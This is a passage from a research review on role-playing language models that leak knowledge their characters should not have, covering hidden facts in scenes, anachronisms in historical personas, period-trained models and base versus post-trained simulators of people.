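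Larger models often leaked more. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use in the language scenes rose from 13.9 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 82.7 in the 9-billion one. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 12.8 points in the small E2B model to 69.7 in the 12-billion one, but fell to 45.7 in the 31-billion one. The smallest models may have leaked so little partly because a model has to understand a sentence before it can leak it. The 31-billion Gemma also responded best to a direct statement, with its net use falling to 3.1 points when the record marked the speech as not understood.

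A second study gave characters in invented communities short, neutral descriptions and tested other kinds of hidden fact. Net use averaged 74.7 points for unheard speech, 35.6 for speech in an unknown language, 60.6 for actions the character could not see and 72.0 for private messages between other people. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. In a test of four of the models, the character chose between two places to search. When Zhang changed the hidden fact to point to place A instead of place B, the share of characters who searched A rose by 49 to 63 points, depending on the kind of scene. In Birch and Bloom's experiment, knowing the violin's location shifted participants' answers by 11 points, though they were predicting another person's search rather than choosing in that person's place.

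### Models that mostly keep the boundary

Zhang also ran the first study's main scenes on six proprietary models, asking only the question about what had been said. On that question, the smaller open-weight models averaged 82 points for speech in an unknown language and 87 for unheard speech. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 did not exceed 1.0 point in any condition, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. When the character was allowed to know the facts, all the proprietary models used them in about 99% of replies, so they were not simply refusing to talk about what had been said.

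Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. Its net use was 26.0 points when the record listed the character's languages and 35.8 when the record marked the speech as not understood, although the more explicit statement had helped the open-weight models. These runs used the lowest reasoning setting available. With high reasoning effort, net use when the record listed the languages fell to 3.0 points, and permitted use remained at 100%. Zhang tried the higher setting only on this model and in this condition.

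Model size alone does not separate the two groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, had a net use of 71.2 points in the language scenes and 78.3 for unheard speech, similar to the smaller open-weight models.

### The layout of the prompt

Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech was 51 points in the first study and at most 4 in the second, although both used the same kind of boundary. To trace the difference, Zhang started with the second study's prompts and replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part from the first. The parts were the general instructions to the model, the character description, the layout of the scene record, and the companion's question. The table gives net use, rounded to whole points.

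| Model | Second study's prompt | Instructions changed | Description changed | Layout changed | Question changed | All four changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 60 | 47 | 85 | 71 | 100 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | not run | 0 | 0 | not run | 21 |

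Changing only the layout of the record raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to 62 points, and changing only the description of the character raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 9 to 68. On 96 new scenes, the same changes raised Gemma from 0 to 96 and Qwen from 6 to 72, so the result held beyond the first set. Permitted use stayed between 80% and 100% on average, so the changes mainly affected how the models handled speech that the character could not hear.

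The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point with all four parts changed. For the remaining models, a good score in one format predicts little about the score in another. The experiment suggests that Gemma-4-31B had not learned a general rule about what characters can know, because such a rule should still work when the same information is rearranged. Zhang also tried the reverse repair, adding features of the second study to the first study's prompts, but Gemma-4-31B still leaked unheard speech at 50 points.

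### Writing as the character or as the author

Zhang suspects that the habit comes from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that a character fails to notice, so a model trained on them has seen many scenes told from an all-knowing point of view. If a model continues a scene from that point of view, asking it to play the character should give much the same result as asking it to write the character's line as the author.

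Whether the model played the character or wrote as the author made little difference. In the third study, characters' lines had a net use of 82 points for unknown languages and 87 for unheard speech when the model played the character, and 76 and 81 when it wrote as the author. The figures were 95 and 97 when the model wrote as a narrator describing the scene. A narrator is allowed to know the hidden fact, so these figures show only that the models could state it when their role permitted it.

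The result fits Zhang's explanation but does not establish it. A model that passes on any relevant information in its input would produce the same pattern without any influence from novels. Examining the models' internal workings might have separated the two possibilities, but Zhang measured only what the models wrote. The result also does not settle whether one agent plays all the characters, because a model can produce the same line whether it is writing as an author or playing a part.

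Letting open-weight models reason before answering had little effect overall. Across seven models, net use changed by less than 1 point for speech in an unknown language. For unheard speech, net use fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18 while its permitted use rose from 61% to 100%. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on speech in an unknown language, with net use rising from 63 to 89.

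A likely reason is that reasoning mostly helps with working out what the character perceived, which these models could already do without it. They failed when they had to leave the hidden fact out of the reply. GLM-4.7-Flash, for example, wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its character still said where the wallet was. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B did improve a good deal with reasoning, so it can help some models limit a character to what it knows, but Zhang's data don't explain why it helped those two.

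### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the character knows only what they could perceive and understand. When Zhang added this rule in the third study, net use fell by about 20 points but stayed above 60, and permitted use fell by 9 points.

Another approach has the model work out the character's point of view before writing. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea, known as perspective filtering, to questions about stories. The idea comes from a psychological theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place and reasoning from there. Zhang's version first asks the model to list only what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from that list. In the first study, this cut net use by 64.7% on average. Permitted use, tested with a character who had a working translator, fell by only 2.0 points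 on average, though by 5.1 points when the speech was in Chinese.

The list helps only if it omits the hidden fact. Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B left the fact out of their lists and leaked almost nothing afterwards. For speech in a language the character didn't know, GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists and Qwen3.5-9B in 53%. Six models listed unheard speech as something the character had heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

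The most reliable remedy is to filter the record before the model sees it. A program removes everything the character can't perceive and replaces it with whatever they could still observe. If Alex hides a glove out of Mira's sight, the model playing Mira is told only that Alex appears to put something away. Zhang calls this the character view. Across all 11 open-weight models, it lowered average net use of hidden facts from 60.7 points to zero and left permitted use practically unchanged (up 0.6 points).

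The table compares five methods on six of the models. Each cell lists net use in points, then permitted use as a percentage.

| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 57 / 90 | 31 / 92 | 46 / 79 | 57 / 94 |
| Whole scene and a written rule | 34 / 93 | 32 / 96 | 27 / 97 | 31 / 97 |
| Model filters the scene itself | 48 / 94 | 2 / 63 | 22 / 82 | 5 / 53 |
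| Program removes the event | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |
| Character view | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |

Models that filtered the scene themselves often removed facts the character was entitled to know. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to the fact that Casey had said something in Japanese, even when the character understood Japanese, and its permitted use in those scenes fell from 86% to 0%. Removing an event altogether looks as good as the character view in the table, but it also removes what the character saw. In a separate test on four models, characters mentioned the visible part of an event in 32% of replies when the program had removed the event, and in 100% under the character view.

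The character view withholds information from the model, as Balog and Bakken's limited memory for simulated ten-year-olds does, so it doesn't test whether the model can avoid using facts its character doesn't know. This hardly matters for a game if its records of who can perceive what are correct, as Zhang's test assumes.

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory system for characters from eight novels that stores each fact with a list of the characters who could know it. Inspector Lestrade, for instance, should not confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street while Lestrade was elsewhere. The test used 4,386 multiple-choice questions, some about facts the character could know (permitted) and some about facts the character could not know (forbidden), which the system should decline to answer. With the lists, the system answered 68.1% of the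 permitted questions correctly and declined 81.2% of the forbidden ones. With the same facts but no lists, it answered 55.0% of the permitted questions correctly and declined 49.8% of the forbidden ones. With randomly assigned lists, it still declined 77.2% of the forbidden questions but answered only 30.5% of the permitted ones correctly, because it could no longer retrieve many facts that the character should have known.

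The same judgements about who could know a fact determined both what the system could retrieve and which answers counted as correct. The test therefore measures the value of accurate lists but does not show how well a system would do with unchecked lists.

Zhang's scenes are also much simpler than a novel. A program generated them from templates, and each is short and contains a single hidden fact. Long scenes with many characters and many secrets remain untested.

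### When the fact is in the model and not in the prompt

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the model learned a fact in training that the character shouldn't know. It used 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. In one example, the model plays William Shakespeare and answers questions about Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. In one run, it has to say whether he knows her. In a separate run, it has to say who taught her to play chess, with five options that include declining to answer. The model should answer "No" in the first run and decline in the second.

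All six models answered some factual questions even though they recognised that the character could not know the answer. GPT-4o gave the right answer to the question about knowing in 91.3% of cases but declined the factual question in only 18.9%. Gemini-3.5-Flash did best, with 94.0% and 64.4%. The scores on the question about knowing may overstate recognition, because a model that always answered "No" would have scored 100%. Zhang's second study avoided this problem by also asking about scenes in which the character could perceive the event, and the four models it tested that way still mostly answered correctly.

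Han and colleagues attribute the failures to knowledge that the models could not suppress, and the counts support this for some models. GPT-5.5 was asked 732 questions about people outside the character's world. In 643 of them it recognised that the person was outside that world, but it answered all 643 instead of declining, 519 of them correctly. It also answered 510 of those 519 correctly when playing the person concerned, so the correct answers were probably not lucky guesses.

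GPT-4o fits the description less well. It answered about 570 such questions after recognising the boundary, but got only 60 right, fewer than random guessing among the four substantive options would have produced. Most of its failures were therefore wrong answers from a character who should have declined, and they show no excess knowledge. The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, since they were told to "select the correct answer" as well as the one the character would most likely give.

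When GPT-4o first had to say, in the same conversation, whether the character knew the other person, it declined the factual question 80.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% when the questions were asked separately. A program could add this first question with little extra work, much like the list that Zhang's prompt requires. Han and colleagues caution that the model may have been staying consistent with the "No" it had just given, rather than applying any limit on what Shakespeare could know.

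The newer models failed mostly on questions about specific people. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit of the character's knowledge but answered anyway in 87.8% of questions about people outside the character's world, compared with 4.5% of questions that asked a historical character about modern things such as smartphones. For Gemini-3.5-Flash, the figures were 55.6% and 6.8%.

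## Characters from the past who know what came later

A modern model's knowledge of later centuries is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a program can't remove it by filtering the prompt. The same is true of its knowledge of Beth Harmon in CHARM. Keeping a character within its era is harder than keeping it from using a single fact, because later knowledge also affects which words the character uses, which explanations come to mind and which questions seem natural.

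A simulated character from the past can be anachronistic without stating a fact they shouldn't know. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) collects passages from books of 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. The passages include encyclopaedia entries on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and on beriberi, a nutritional deficiency that writers of the time often explained as a fungal disease. In another passage, a writer in 1913 described sunrise on the moon in rich colours, since nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. To write that passage, a model has to imagine the moon as someone who had never seen such photographs would, which takes more than leaving them unmentioned. Underwood and colleagues doubt that making a model forget an era would be easier than training a new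 one, because the model would have to forget "not a single fact but a whole social context".

### Asking the dead about later presidents

People can't know what happened after their death, so this limit on a character's knowledge is easy to check. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. The characters had to name a particular US president, such as the 41st, or the president in a given year up to 30 years before or after their death. Without a persona, the models answered every question correctly. The researchers expected the characters to answer questions about their own lifetimes and decline the rest.

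Models playing historical characters rarely declined to answer questions about the time after the character's death. Llama-3.1-8B declined 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano hardly ever did. Even the refusals often included an answer, as about 60% of Llama's did. When asked about the 46th president, a simulated Marie Curie said that she didn't know and would ask her husband, then reported that he had told her it was Joe Biden. Claude's refusals also became more common gradually over the years around the character's death, whereas a firm boundary would have produced a jump.

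Playing a character also made the answers less accurate. Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 100% to 92%, and Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano lost about eight points each. Accuracy also fell when the models played living public figures. On yes-or-no questions about whether an artwork came out in a particular year, Llama's accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 38.6%. Random guessing would score 50%, so something must have pushed Llama's characters towards the wrong answer. They may have been denying that works released after their death existed, which would be in character but counted as an error.

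Bai and colleagues also studied the open models with probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a property, such as a date, from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. When the prompt asked Llama about a person, a probe could distinguish dead people from living ones almost perfectly. When the prompt told Llama to play that person, the probe was right about 85% of the time. Under both prompts, probes for whether the person was alive in a given year were less accurate for years closer to the person's death.

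Another probe estimated the year of a presidential term. When the model played a character, the probe's typical error rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years for Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years for Gemma. The probe still put the terms in nearly the right order, so Bai and colleagues think that playing a character shifts the model's whole timeline. Probes are limited evidence, because a model may not use the information that a researcher can read from it.

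The researchers then wrote a stricter prompt that gave the character's year of death, forbade any later knowledge, and told the model to compare that year with the date asked about before answering. Refusals of questions about the time after the character's death rose by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 66.1 for Gemma. But accuracy on the questions the models did answer fell by 6.5% for Llama and 8.1% for Gemma compared with the ordinary role-play prompt, and the probes' estimates of dates also got worse. Bai and colleagues conclude that a model can't fully keep to a character's timeline and to its own at once. Some of the loss may instead arise because the models were now declining most of the later questions, so the two accuracy figures come from partly different sets of answers.

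Whether the characters were wrong to answer depends on what the user wants. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some people would like a Marilyn Monroe who can discuss current politics, and the ordinary prompt, "You are" followed by a name, doesn't rule that out. The stricter prompt had a large effect, which suggests that much of the excess came from the ambiguity of the ordinary one.

### The right point in a life

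Characters in novels change over the course of the story, so a model playing one may have to match a particular chapter as well as a lifespan. TimeChara, a 2024 benchmark by Ahn and colleagues, questions models playing characters at set points in a story and checks whether their knowledge fits that point. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they also behave as the character would at that point. In one example, a former bully contacts Harry Potter after ten years and asks for help. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and agree late in the series.

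Song and colleagues' main test covers 25 characters from five novels, including *Anna Karenina* and *Don Quixote*. For each character, they described how values, motives or relationships change over the book, calling each description an arc. A language model then scored the simulated characters' replies from 1 to 100 against a reference reply for that stage of the story.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 when the prompt gave only the character's name and the current chapter. It scored 52.1 with added context in TimeChara's format, 57.7 with the best of the other existing formats, and 62.4 with the character's arc up to that chapter. The arc was the best kind of context for all six models, by 2.2 to 8.4 points.

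For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B, naming the trait that changes and the stage the character had reached worked almost as well as giving the full arc, with about a fortieth of the text. An arc that belonged to another character in the same novel didn't help Qwen3-32B at all. These models could apparently play an earlier Harry when the prompt specified his stage of development, but the chapter number alone was not enough.

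However, the same chain of language models produced both the arcs and the reference replies, so a model that receives an arc has an advantage in matching the reference. Human readers checked the arcs for the main test, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that other readings of a character would be just as defensible. The scores also don't show how much of the mismatch is excess maturity, because a young Harry who forgives too soon loses points, and so does one whose reply fits no stage of the story.

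### Writing like 1914

The moon passage shows that knowing the date isn't enough to stay true to an era. Underwood and colleagues compared three ways to make a model write like a book from 1905 to 1914. They prompted GPT-4o with the publication date and either one or 20 examples of period prose. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the existing model further, on passages from the period. Finally, they used GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914.

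The researchers judged the results in three ways. A classifier trained on two centuries of American English estimated when each passage was written, and they used JSD to compare the spread of its estimates for real and generated passages. Expert readers judged whether answers to questions about the period were plausible for a writer in 1914. Other experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real book. A dash marks a test the researchers did not run.

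| Source of the text | JSD from real passages | Judged plausible | Picked as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | – | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.310 | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, 20 examples | 0.350 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 | – | – |
| Real books, 1905–1914 | 0 | – | 56% |

Prompting failed on every measure, and 20 examples worked no better than one. When asked to continue a 1913 passage about colour film and cold light, GPT-4o wrote about "wildlife and candid human photography". Prompted models also added disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that..." in up to 20% of replies, depending on the model. These disclaimers reveal later knowledge, but the plausibility scores didn't penalise them.

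After fine-tuning, readers could still tell the model's answers from the real ones, although the classifier could not. If readers had been unable to, they would have picked the two about equally often, around 43% each. The classifier probably relies on coarse features of style, so a low JSD is weak evidence that a passage contains no modern ideas.

The readers' judgements also have limits. They agreed on whether an answer was plausible 79.4% of the time, which is only moderate agreement given that they called most answers plausible. They often had to look things up, and research could not easily settle some questions, such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

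GPT-1914 matched the period's style without any prompting about dates, but its writing was less coherent. When it continued the same 1913 passage, it wrote that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least". Neither test with human readers included it, so the case for it rests on the classifier results and the absence of later ideas in its training text. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation of the past may require a model trained on period text from the start. Training GPT-1914 would have cost about $1,440, compared with $29.50 for the fine-tuned models that the readers judged.

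### Forecasts from a past date

A prompted cutoff is an instruction to ignore everything after a given date. Bai and colleagues' stricter prompt is one example. If prompted cutoffs worked, they would be especially useful for forecasting. A researcher could tell a model that it is January 2008, ask how house prices will move that year, and immediately check the forecast against the real figures. The danger is lookahead bias, in which a model's forecasts benefit from having read what happened. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that what looks like foresight could then be memory of the outcome.

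This kind of leak is harder to see than Marie Curie's. A character who names Joe Biden has plainly broken the rule, but a forecast that leans towards the real outcome looks the same as a good forecast. One way to detect the leak is to compare a model's accuracy on questions settled before and after the end of its training, as Douven did. Douven did not tell the models to ignore anything, but the same comparison could test whether such an instruction works. If it does, accuracy on the older questions should fall to about the level on the newer ones, provided both sets are equally hard.

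Other researchers train a separate model for each date instead of relying on an instruction. A model whose training text ends in 2011 can't have memorised the events of 2012. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several such families. TiMaGPT consists of 12 small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

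### Models trained only on old text

Historians also need models with a training cutoff, but a much earlier one. A period-trained model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained one with 1.2 billion parameters on 136,302 digitised documents from 1800 to 1875 in *TIMECAPSULE*. Larger models followed the same approach. Ranke-4B, a family of models by a group of economic historians, has 4 billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. TypewriterLM, by Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 in *Introducing talkie*.

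When GPT-5.1 plays a Victorian engineer, everything it learned about aeroplanes is still in its weights. The prompt makes the model less likely to write about them, but different wording, a longer conversation or another character, such as a helpful husband, may bring the knowledge out. If a model's training text never described an aeroplane, no wording can bring out a description. Grigorian and Yaghoobian write that their model doesn't pretend not to know about the aeroplane, because it "cannot know". For the same reason, such models could help test whether a capable agent is behind the personas.

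When asked about a computer, TimeCapsule wrote that "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied". Grigorian and Yaghoobian suggest that a Victorian might have linked computers to disease because computation brought to mind life insurance statistics, which in turn brought to mind disease. They did not test this explanation. TimeCapsule is a small model and might have produced a medical passage in response to an unfamiliar word anyway, since medical texts make up 7% of its documents. Either way, it showed no knowledge of electronic computers.

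A model can also seem ignorant of later events when it has some information about them. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and expressed doubt that there would be a second world war.

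### How later text slips in

Such leaks usually start with a wrong date. Most English-language projects use digitised library books, whose catalogue entries give a year of publication. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. The catalogue listed each volume under the year its series began, so volumes printed decades later passed the date filter. Old books also carry modern additions, such as an editor's introduction or a library's stamp. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model by Grigorian and Yaghoobian, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, wrote "Digitized by Google".

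Programs that turn images of pages into text often make spelling errors on old print. Newer programs based on language models make fewer, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the transcription.

Classical Chinese is a harder case, because the open collections don't say when each book was written. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese text from before 1840. His first method dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. Most of the resulting collection dated from 1644 or earlier, but it had twentieth-century material scattered through it. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

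For the second attempt, a language model sorted books by title, catalogue category and opening lines, and a set of rules then removed passages that contained later names or dates. Liu checked for signs of later text that the rules had not used, and still found at least four whole books probably written after 1840 and one medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor.

Researchers also look for leaks in the finished model by measuring surprisal, which is how improbable the model finds a text:

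surprisal of a token = −log₂ (the probability the model gave it).

A token has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the probability was 1/1,024. Accounts of events after the cutoff should therefore have a higher surprisal than accounts of earlier events. Some passages are hard for any model to predict, so Liu divided his model's surprisal by that of a modern one, Qwen2.5-7B. He used a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase of 38%. When he repeated the calculation with four other modern models, the ratio barely changed between the two periods.

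But the increase was gradual and began before 1840. Liu explains that the court chronicles in his collection end in 1820. In smaller models he trained, adding the later chronicles cut the increase from 33% to 16%. So the measure mainly reflects which sources a model was trained on, and it did not detect the late material that Liu found by searching the books.

Luo and colleagues also tested leakage by asking models to explain and date historical events. No model gave a fully correct answer about more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This is evidence against leakage only if the model can recall events from before its cutoff. TimeCapsule, for example, leaked nothing, but it also failed every question about its own period.

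### What is lost with the modern text

The table shows the models' scores on standard tests that Luo and colleagues ran, with two modern models for comparison. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday event, so guessing would score about 25%. The last column is the share of events before the cutoff that the model could explain and date correctly. For GPT-1900, TypewriterLM and talkie, that column uses versions further trained to follow instructions.

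| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text up to | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 | 1875 | 30.3% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 | 1900 | 36.7% | 32.3% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 13 | 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.8% | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 2025 | 77.4% | 65.9% | not run |

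Talkie has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but did much worse. It did only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of its size. Part of the gap comes from the tests, which use modern English and subjects. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of HellaSwag questions in the style and setting of an earlier century, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text and found that removing questions about things later than talkie's training text roughly halved the difference between the two models.

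The rest probably comes from the training text, which is scarcer and full of scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions of the same books. Automatically cleaning the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

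Teaching a period-trained model to hold a conversation can introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues took talkie's first practice dialogues from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. For later stages they used Claude models to rate talkie's answers and to chat with it, and an earlier version of talkie began to answer in numbered lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words from a historical source passage and common function words. TypewriterLM still followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, which had learned from answers that modern models wrote without that limit.

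A period-trained model also covers a whole period rather than a single year. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie, when asked who is president of the United States, may name Herbert Hoover, who held the office in 1930. It may also answer that Mr. Buchanan is president and Mr. Lincoln will probably succeed him, which would have been right around 1860. A character played by talkie in 1860 can therefore know what happened in 1920.

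The cutoff also doesn't limit a character to what one person of the time would have known. Parliamentary and legal records make up 37% of TimeCapsule's documents, and its text uses masculine pronouns about five times as often as feminine ones. Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that working-class people and oral traditions are underrepresented. If the model played a farm labourer of 1850, it could not give him knowledge of aeroplanes, but it could still give him the contents of a medical treatise.

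## What pretraining and post-training each contribute

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, teaches a model only to predict text, which is a different task from predicting people. Even a model that predicted text perfectly could simulate a farm labourer who knows the contents of a medical treatise. Post-training then adds other habits. Either stage could give a simulated participant too much knowledge, and a short calculation shows how much pretraining could produce by itself.

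### A perfect predictor that is still too accurate

Many kinds of document could begin the way a given prompt does. Ms. Huang's prompt might open a quiz with an answer key, a textbook exercise or the records of an experiment. Write d for a kind of document. The probability of an answer is a sum over these kinds, each weighted by how likely it is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(answer | d, prompt).

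Take an invented case. A perfect predictor gives 80% of the weight to texts that always print the right answer and 20% to records of real people, who are right 30% of the time. The probability of a correct answer is

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86.

Simulated people are then right 86% of the time and real people 30%, but the predictor has made no error, because 86% of texts that begin like this prompt do continue with the right answer. Only 14% of the simulated answers are wrong, so their interquartile range is zero.

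If the prompt made it nearly certain that the text was a record of real answers, with a weight of 95%, the figure would be

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335.

Moving from the first case to the second takes strong evidence. The odds in favour of real records have to rise from 1:4 to 19:1, so by Bayes' rule the new prompt's wording must favour such records 76 times as strongly as the old prompt's did. A title and a surname probably add very little, since characters in textbook exercises have surnames too. Even with a 95% weight on real records, the simulation would give far too many correct answers to hard questions. If only 2% of real people knew the answer, 6.9% of simulated participants would, more than three times the real rate.

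A faithful simulator has to match both the chance that the person knows the answer and the spread of their wrong answers if they don't. In the invented case, the wrong answers are mistakes people really make, because they all come from records of real people, but there are 14 of them in every 100 answers instead of 70. The control experiment that changed simulated pupils' answers at random produced about the right number of errors, but on the wrong questions.

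### Mixtures of speakers

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) assumed that a model's text comes from a combination of many distributions, and that a well-chosen context can bring out the one belonging to a particular group of people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express a similar idea as a formula for conversation:

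p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Here c is the conversation so far, u is what a speaker says next, and z is the speaker's hidden state, which includes their emotions, beliefs and goals. A persona mixture model, as Kang and colleagues call it, produces a reply by first drawing a speaker who fits the conversation and then drawing something that speaker would say. They regard base models as the closest existing thing to one. Pretraining moves a model's probabilities closer to those of the text people wrote, so with enough representative text the model should approach the formula.

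The formula has the same form and the same weakness as the sum over documents, with speakers in place of kinds of document. Whoever wrote the answer key is also a speaker, and people probably write down facts they know far more often than they record not knowing them. A base model could therefore weight speakers exactly as its training text does and still give too much weight to well-informed ones.

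Kang and colleagues also note that a short description fits many people. One run of Ms. Huang's prompt might give her a chemistry degree and another might not, and neither would be an error, because the prompt allows both. A researcher who wants the same Ms. Huang throughout has to add each new detail to the prompt before asking the next question. Starting from a long life story or a sample of the person's own conversation also helps. They say post-training makes this method less effective, because it gives the model a single assistant personality that hardly depends on the conversation.

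### Base models and their post-trained versions in conversation

Kang and colleagues tested these ideas on pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They used five collections of English conversations: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and chatbots, and two sets of dialogues about tasks such as booking a restaurant or planning a trip. Each model wrote eight versions of what a person said next. The base models received only the conversation, ending with the speaker's label. The instruction-tuned models also received an instruction to continue as that person, so the prompts differed as well as the training.

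One measure is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. A perplexity of 13 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. If a model has learned how people write, its perplexity should be about the same for people's replies as for its own.

Another measure, MAUVE, compares the full set of people's replies with the full set of the model's. A program turns each reply into a list of numbers representing its content, groups similar replies into clusters, and compares how the two sets are spread over the clusters. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. The table gives some of the Reddit results.

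| Model | Version | Perplexity, people's replies | Perplexity, own replies | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Post-trained | 23.2 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-24B | Base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-24B | Post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 |
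| Qwen3-14B | Post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 |

The full results cover six pairs of base and post-trained models on five collections. In all 30 comparisons, the post-trained model had a higher perplexity on people's replies than its base model. Most post-trained models also had a low perplexity on their own replies, meaning they wrote predictable text.

In 26 of the 30 base-model results that Kang and colleagues report, the model's own replies had the higher perplexity, by a factor of up to 2.5, which doesn't quite fit their description of "near-parity" between the two perplexities. Base models seem to err slightly in the other direction, producing text that is less predictable than people's, much as davinci's guesses at the number of bones spread more widely than real guesses.

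On Reddit and the chatbot conversations, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, compared with 0.50 to 0.90 for their post-trained versions. The advantage was less clear on the task dialogues, where no base model scored above 0.71 and, on one collection, two post-trained models slightly outscored their base models.

Perplexity and MAUVE reflect how people phrase things and what they talk about, but neither tests whether a simulated speaker knows about as much as a real person would. A simulated Reddit user could write like everyone else on Reddit and still give the exact melting point of aluminium.

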